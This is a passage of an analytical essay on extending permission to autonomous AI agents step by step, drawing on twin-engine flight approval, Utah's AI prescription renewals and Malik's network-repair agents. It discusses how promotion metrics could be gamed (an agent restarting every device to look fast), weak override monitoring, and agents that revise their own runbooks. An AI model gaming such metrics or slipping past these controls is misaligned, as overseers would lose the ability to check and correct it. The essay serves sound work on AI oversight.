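Promotion depends on five measures: the share of incidents the agent resolves correctly, how long it takes to resolve them, the share of its actions that were unnecessary or wrong, how often the system rolls back its changes, and how often people override it. The agent has to meet a threshold on all five for a minimum period. Using several measures makes it harder to earn promotion by a bad method. For example, an agent that restarted every device at the first alarm might resolve many incidents quickly, but too many of its restarts would be unnecessary.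 The override rate is probably the weakest measure, because it also falls when people stop checking.

Demotion is partly automatic. If the agent fails too often on one category of incident, it drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice only. Repeated overrides trigger a review.

Other controls apply to each repair. Before an agent restarts a faulty router, the system estimates how much disruption the restart could cause. It checks which services and customers depend on the router, whether other equipment can carry the traffic, and whether work elsewhere on the network could make an outage worse. If the backup router is already down for maintenance, the restart could cut off everyone who depends on the pair, so the system should block it and call an engineer. Before an agent changes a device's settings, the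 system saves the old ones. After the change, a separate agent monitors the device for a set period, and the system automatically restores the old settings if the device gets worse.

Malik's idea is to learn from what engineers do instead of asking them to explain it. The system records engineers' commands, decisions and checks during real incidents. It looks for patterns across incidents of the same type and turns them into a runbook, which covers when to use the procedure, what to do at each decision point and how to tell whether it worked. It tests the runbook against past incidents and revises it as agents use it. This suits frequent faults, which leave many examples to compare. But the system can copy habits that worked by luck, and as agents take over the routine work, engineers will provide fewer new examples.

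Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without a person. Fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and none of those repairs affected customers. Malik, the sole author, works for the operator. The paper gives no incident counts or numerical thresholds for promotion and demotion, so an outsider can't tell how much evidence the agents needed for each step.

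In the companion paper, Malik reports a resolution rate of 96.6% for "qualified" incidents, and says that the agents went from 12 categories of incident to 47 in six months without causing a severe one. But the paper doesn't give the number of qualified incidents. At 3,000 incidents a day, the network has about 540,000 in six months. A record with no severe incidents would rule out severe-incident rates above about 1 in 1,800 if the agents handled 1% of that total, or above 1 in 90,000 if they handled half.

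The missing count also matters for unnecessary repairs. If agents handled a tenth of the daily incidents, an unnecessary-repair rate just under 5% would mean up to 15 such repairs a day. The network can apparently tolerate these, but a smaller company with no spare equipment might not be able to.

Repairs that used to take 10.2 hours on average now take five minutes. Some of that difference may be because the agents handle simpler faults, which engineers may already have fixed faster than average, but a 122-fold improvement is too large for this to explain most of it.

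### Failures too rare to count

All three schemes begin where mistakes do little damage, count events that happen often, and limit the harm while the count is growing:

| | Twin-engine flights | Utah prescriptions | Azure agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Engine shutdowns | Physicians' disagreements with the AI | Resolutions, repair times, unnecessary actions, rollbacks, overrides |
| What limits harm | Airports within reach, fuel reserves | A restricted list of drugs | Blast-radius checks, rollback |
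| What narrows permission | A shared or systemic cause | A decision by the state | Too many failures |

Automatic demotion works only if the operator can tolerate the failures that trigger it. A rule that demotes an agent after three bad restarts in a day is reasonable, but a similar rule wouldn't be adequate for deleting databases with no backup, because even one wrong deletion loses data permanently.

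The FAA's method suggests a better approach: break the disaster into steps that are each common enough to measure. The online shop permanently loses a table only if its agent deletes the wrong one and the backup then fails to restore. Suppose the shop wants this to happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 deletions. Testing that directly would take about 300,000 deletions without a permanent loss. The shop could instead show that the agent chooses the wrong table in fewer than 1 in 1,000 proposals, which takes about 3,000 proposals checked by a person, and that backups fail in fewer than 1 in 100 restores, which takes about 300 test restores. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000.

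Like the engine calculation, this requires independent failures, so the shop would need to keep the backup where the agent can't reach it.

### The same fault in every copy

Copies of an agent, like engines serviced by the same mechanic, can all have the same fault. They start with the same model and often have the same instructions, so if one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too.

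For critical decisions, Malik's system requires several separate runs of a model to agree. Suppose each run is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that three runs are all wrong is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. But suppose 1% of incidents would mislead every run, for example because a runbook lists the wrong device. All three would then be wrong about once in 100 incidents, which is 80 times as often. Malik's system also checks plans with ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. Those checks are likely to be more independent, because such programs fail for different reasons than a language model does.

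Shared faults also affect how operators should use a pooled record. A thousand copies can complete 30,000 repairs in a day, but if they all misunderstand the same rare alarm, the record won't show the fault until that alarm occurs. All the copies might then make the same bad repair within minutes. Malik's limits on how many devices agents can change at once should contain some of this damage.

Operators could also adapt the limit on dual maintenance by not updating every copy of an agent at once, and by not updating an agent on the same day as the program that checks its work.

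### Actions that cannot be undone

Malik's safety framework requires every action to be reversible, although it also has a category for "destructive" ones. That requirement is realistic for most changes to a router's settings but much harder to meet for an agent that sends emails, publishes private data or deletes files.

One response is to always require a person's approval for such actions, however good the agent's record becomes. This is simple, but people approve carelessly when they see too many requests, so it works best when few actions need approval.

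Making the action reversible is often better. Railway did this by waiting 48 hours before deleting anything. The same delay wouldn't help the shop at two in the morning, because the old orders would still be filling the disk. But the agent could copy the table to cheap storage elsewhere, check the copy and then delete the original. If the shop kept the copy for more than three months, the finance team would have time to notice that the orders were missing.

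### Must a new model earn permission again?

Approval for long twin-engine flights applies to a particular combination of aircraft and engine, so it doesn't automatically cover a new engine. The FAA can accept fewer than the usual 250,000 engine-hours of service if the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft, but the FAA's *Appendix K* requires the new aircraft's service to make up a significant part of the total.

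For the Boeing 777, the FAA created a route to approval that required no service record. The manufacturer had to show that the new aircraft lacked the design flaws of earlier ones, pass demanding tests on the ground and in the air, and run a system for reporting and fixing problems before and after approval.

Operators of agents could similarly test a new model on every incident where the old one failed. The comparison is weaker for software, though, because engineers can't yet reliably trace a language model's bad decision to its cause. With a shutdown, they can often identify the part responsible and show that the new design avoids the problem. A new model that passes the old tests might still make the same kind of mistake in a slightly different situation.

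A new version can be better on average and worse at one dangerous task, so it shouldn't get full credit for the old version's record. But restarting the whole count for every new version is impractical when a count can take 150 days. As a compromise, engineers can run the new version on the cases the old one handled and look for differences. If it would have acted differently in 300 of 30,000 cases, they could review those 300 and reduce the agent's authority only where the changes looked risky.

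The FAA approves aircraft and airlines separately, which suggests another way to avoid repeating tests. An airline's dispatchers and maintenance procedures are still tested after it buys a new engine. Similarly, the shop's 300 successful test restores would still count after it changed models, because they tested the backup. The 3,000 checked proposals tested the agent's judgement, so the shop would need to rebuild at least part of that record.

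This is harder at Level 4 in Malik's scheme, because an agent that revises its own runbooks can change its behaviour without a new model. A cautious operator would treat each revised runbook as new and return the agent to supervised work for that category of incident.

### The cost of waiting

Withholding permission has costs too. Let d be the cost of waiting for a person, H the cost of a harmful mistake, and p the chance that the agent makes one. On average, letting the agent act is cheaper if p × H is less than d. After n harmless actions, the rule of three says that p could still be as high as 3/n, so a cautious operator would wait until

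n ≈ 3H / d

Suppose the shop loses $300 an hour when it can't take orders, and an engineer takes half an hour to respond, so waiting costs $150. If clearing the wrong temporary files costs at most $1,500, about 30 clean runs would be enough to extend permission. If deleting a table without a backup costs $60,000, the shop would need about 1,200 clean deletions, which would take a century at one a month. With a tested backup that cut the loss to $1,500, it would need only 30 deletions, or two and a half years. The amounts are invented, but they show that reducing the harm can extend permission much faster than accumulating a record.

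The formula works only if H includes everyone's losses. A company that counts only its own losses will extend permission too early, for the same reason that it may spend too little on safe procedures.

Malik argues that companies are more often too slow to widen permission. Before the agents could act alone, their recommendations were 94% accurate, but getting approval still took extensive demonstrations. Malik thinks companies focus on the worst possible failure instead of the expected one, and judge AI errors more harshly than human errors. That may be true of routine network repairs, where mistakes do little harm and waiting used to take hours. It is less convincing for actions whose worst outcome accounts for most of the expected loss. At 94% accuracy, 18 of every 300 recommendations are also wrong, so the case for letting the agents act alone depended heavily on the checks and rollback.

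Waiting to widen an agent's permission does little harm if a person is available to approve its work, because the work still gets done and the record keeps growing. An acne patient whose prescription needs a physician's approval may lose a few hours. The harm is greater for someone in a rural area who can't find a doctor to renew a blood pressure drug. To compare the risk of waiting with the risk of widening permission, Utah would need to know how many patients would have gone without their medicine and how many received the wrong renewal.

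The value of extra permission also tends to shrink with each step. The limit for twins rose from 120 to 180 minutes in three and a half years, but the FAA took 18 more years to adopt general rules for longer distances. Engines had met the stricter standard well before then. The delay probably cost airlines fairly little, because the 180-minute limit had already opened most of the world to twins, and the remaining routes crossed places such as the Antarctic, where a diversion is most dangerous.
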